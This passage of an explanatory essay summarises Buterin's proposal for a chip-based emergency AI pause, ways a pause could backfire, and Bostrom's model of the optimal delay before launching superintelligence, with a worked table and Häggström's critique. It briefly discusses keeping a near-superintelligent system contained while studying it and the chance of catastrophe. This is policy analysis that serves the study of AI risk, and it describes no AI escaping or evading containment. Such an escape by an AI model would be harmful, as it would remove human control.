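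Buterin suggests preparing for a shorter emergency pause. Governments could require industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. If AI began to look dangerous, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He thinks people could achieve much more in that time than in ordinary years, because they would treat the danger as an emergency.

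A badly designed pause could make AI progress more sudden. If larger training runs were banned for two years while companies kept adding hardware at the fourfold yearly rate seen until 2024, they could use 16 times as much computing power as soon as the ban ended. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) includes this among the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire, along with secret projects, military competition and cheating on international agreements.

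The map of *Superintelligence* also includes an argument for starting AI research early. The argument is that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and that an effort begun while the technology is still primitive will take longer to succeed, leaving more time to prepare. Whatever its merits in 2014, this argument gives little reason to hurry now that the large effort exists.

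### How long would be worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how long a delay would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In the simplest version of his model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately would therefore increase their average life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above about 97%.

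The 97% figure comes from comparing only two choices, launching now and never launching, so it isn't a recommendation to accept that risk. It also depends on accepting a high chance of immediate death in exchange for a small chance of an extremely long life, which most people would refuse. When Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves, he usually finds that the best delay is between a few months and a few years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast, and waiting is hardly worthwhile if it improves very slowly.

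A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the case for waiting depends on what people want to protect. Let p be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and suppose that safety research reduces p at a rate of 10% a year. Let m be the yearly chance of losing the benefits of superintelligence by waiting. Waiting is worthwhile as long as 0.1p is greater than m(1 − p). In the table, p starts at 20%.

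| What people want to avoid while waiting | Yearly risk (m) | Level of p at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own deaths | 2.5% | 20% | none |
| Human extinction, in a dangerous world | 0.5% | 4.8% | 14 years |
| Human extinction, in a safer world | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |

The 2.5% figure corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life. Two people who agreed about every risk could therefore still disagree about when to launch. Someone who cares only about people alive today might want to launch immediately, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival might prefer to wait 30 years. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations for later work, so his paper doesn't settle whether a delay until 2040 would be too long. In *Full speed ahead*, the risk researcher Olle Häggström calls the paper's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances,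 abhorrent.

Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters. He expects safety research to advance fastest when researchers can test a real system that is capable of becoming superintelligent but hasn't yet been deployed. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is reasonable if developers can recognise the right moment and keep the system contained while they study it. The plan would be much riskier if capability were growing explosively by then, since a pause of a few weeks could be too long and competitors might refuse to wait.

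Medical progress could delay superintelligence by giving people less reason to hurry, even if they care only about those alive today. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that they could reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long, and their risk of dying during those 50 years would be lower than it now is over ten.
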